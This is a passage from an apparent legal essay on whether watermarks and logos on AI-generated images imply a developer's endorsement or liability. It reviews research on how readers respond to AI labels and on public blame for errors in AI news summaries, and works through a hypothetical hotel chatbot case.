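The argument that the law compels developers to mark their outputs also has limits, because neither California nor the EU requires a developer to put its logo on a picture. The marking the law does require is mostly invisible to an ordinary viewer, and the visible logo is usually the company's own choice, presumably for advertising. A developer could hardly argue in court that the law forced it to display its brand. But the natural reading of the logo is "made with our tool", and a developer whose name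 appears on millions of strangers' pictures has a strong argument that no sensible person would take it as approval of each one.

The developer's own publicity could weaken that argument. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology can do. If a developer advertised its label as a sign that people can trust a picture, a claimant could rely on the advertising as the van buyer relied on Texaco's slogan, and the label would remind viewers of that promise.

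Even when a mark is not an endorsement, it can help a claimant in three ways. It identifies a company to approach, which is very useful when a picture has passed through dozens of accounts. It makes denial harder, because a developer with a detection tool can check whether its system produced the file. The unique identifier may also connect the picture to a particular customer, if the developer has kept the records.

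Some claimants will want to argue that a company able to trace its outputs can also control them. The Hamm judges reasoned similarly when they treated the clinic's repair of its chatbot as proof that it could limit the chatbot's answers. But the clinic had changed what its chatbot would produce, whereas tracing happens after the output exists. Tracing shows that a developer could have recognised a harmful picture once somebody complained, not that it could have prevented the picture. Traceability is therefore most relevant where liability begins with notice.

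### What readers make of labels

Experiments on labels mostly measure belief and trust, which bear on endorsement only indirectly. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock social media feed and asked how much they trusted each image or video and believed its claim. The participants then rated the same feed with provenance details available. Trust and belief mostly fell for deceptive posts, especially for images assembled from several sources, but they also fell for some honest posts. Records marked as incomplete or invalid lowered trust and belief further.

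The researchers concluded that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with the credibility of the picture. Three of the five worked for Adobe or the BBC, which both have a stake in provenance technology, so they had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Everyone saw the feed without labels first, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the same downward effect in a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most earlier work. Half the participants read an article labelled as AI-generated and the other half read it unlabelled. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment with ten label designs.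 All ten led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but people's trust in the label varied with the design.

LeeYouk reviews thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The participants apparently reacted little to that difference, although lawyers distinguish sharply between a mark a company chose and one a statute imposed. Readers may also not know which marks the law requires.

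In LeeYouk's own study, fifteen viewers assessed nine posts with AI-generated or AI-edited images of the conflict between the United States and Iran. Some posts included detailed records of how the creator had used AI. Viewers who thought well of the disclosure did not consistently trust what the picture showed. Fifteen people are too few to establish how common this is, but the result suggests that some viewers can judge whether a picture is true separately from whether its origin is honestly disclosed, which many of Feng's participants seemed unable to do.

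These results make it harder for a claimant to argue that a mark made the content believable. An AI label seems to work more like a warning, and a person who noticed one had, if anything, less reason to rely on the picture.

Pictures without a label may give stronger false reassurance than labeled ones. LeeYouk cites an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, but participants became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Once people expect labels, they may take a missing one as a good sign, which would be a mistake because platforms often fail to apply them. No brand owner would be to blame for that mistake, since no brand appears.

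None of these experiments isolated the effect of a well-known company's logo. The label "AI-generated" puts many people off, while a famous name may reassure them, and a watermark that carries the name might do both. Participants were also not asked whether they thought the toolmaker had approved the picture or would pay if it was misleading. A simple test would show matched groups the same picture with no mark, a plain "AI-generated" label or the developer's logo, and ask each group both questions.

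### Whom people blame when a summary is wrong

Research on news comes closer to the question of responsibility, although it concerns names in AI answers and not watermarks. In 2025 the BBC published a survey of 2,000 people in Britain about errors in AI summaries of news. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reports these answers:

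| View | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate | 36% |
| The government or regulators should set and enforce rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even if AI summarisation caused the error | 23% |
| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news (instinctive agreement) | 35% |

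The last two figures differ by twelve points although the statements are similar, which suggests that the answers depend a good deal on how the BBC worded the question. ASIS International adds that every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that 42% of adults trust the original outlet less if the AI answer contained errors.

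Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* combined an April and May 2025 online survey of 2,000 British adults aged 16 to 75 with six workshops. It found that 63% looked to the government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible.

This is good evidence that people blame a company whose name appears on a summary, but much weaker evidence that they believe the company approved the text. Someone can think a newspaper should protect its name, or should have stopped the AI company from using its articles, without supposing that an editor read the summary. The respondents were also giving opinions about who should be responsible, not describing what they believed when they read a particular summary or what they did because of it. A claim based on reliance needs both that belief and an action that resulted from it.

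People may answer differently again when asked to assign blame for a specific wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an earlier experiment with scenarios based on publicised AI failures. When the scenario involved a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The study also distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. The BBC asked who "should be held responsible", so respondents may have had either in mind.

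For publishers, the figures are more useful as evidence against AI companies. If four in ten people think less of a newspaper because of somebody else's summary, the newspaper has suffered the kind of reputational harm that trademark law exists to prevent. The harm is also common. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 AI answers to news questions in May and June 2025 and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them, including claims that the cited source did not support. A news outlet's name beside an AI answer therefore doesn't reliably show where the statement came from.

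### The room picture, and a picture that a user posts

The watermark on the picture in the Harbour chat is accurate, because the developer's model generated the image. It is irrelevant to the refund claim, which is about the assistant's words.

Suppose the traveller complained that the picture showed a balcony the room does not have. The hotel would be the obvious defendant, because it was using the assistant to show guests its own rooms, and no reasonable guest would think the AI company had inspected them. The watermark might help the hotel slightly, because a guest who recognised it would know the picture was not a photograph. But many guests would not recognise it, and the hotel could have warned them with a caption such as "illustration, not your room".

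The hidden mark would be more useful to the traveller's lawyer. If the developer complied with California's rules, the file would normally record the developer's name, the model version, the time and an identifier. The time could confirm that the picture came from that conversation. The developer's records might link the identifier to the unnamed vendor's account, and a court could order the developer to disclose that account. The refund promise might have no such record, because California's rules do not cover text. A screenshot of the whole chat would preserve the words, but a watermark in the picture could not prove that nobody had edited the text.

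If the chain had added its own identity signature to every picture that its hotels' assistants produced, it would struggle to describe its name as a mere record of origin, because such a signature is designed to show that the chain authorised the content. A chain that wants to combat fake Harbour advertisements, as the sneaker brand did, should sign pictures that somebody has checked and leave the assistant's improvised ones unsigned.

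Now suppose someone uses the developer's public image tool, without the hotel's involvement, to create a picture of a Harbour bedroom full of bedbugs. They post it as a photograph, and guests cancel their bookings. The developer's watermark is the same as it was in the hotel's chat window, but the user chose the subject and published the result. xAI had to answer for Grok's post because it ran the account, whereas here the account belongs to the user. The hotel's main claim is against the user, and the watermark helps by showing that the picture is synthetic and perhaps by leading to the account that made it. The developer becomes a more plausible defendant if it keeps hosting the picture after the hotel complains and the developer's own tool confirms the picture's origin.

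The user may also have edited the picture. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) points out that a durable watermark such as Meta's Stable Signature keeps attributing an image to the AI model no matter how much a person changes it afterwards. If the model drew an ordinary bedroom and the user painted in the insects, the picture would still carry the developer's mark, even though the user added the only harmful part.

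The mark can also make a real image look AI-generated. If a guest posts a genuine photograph of bedbugs in the hotel, somebody could paste the developer's logo onto it so that people dismiss it as AI. The developer's name would then be on a picture that its tool did not create or edit.
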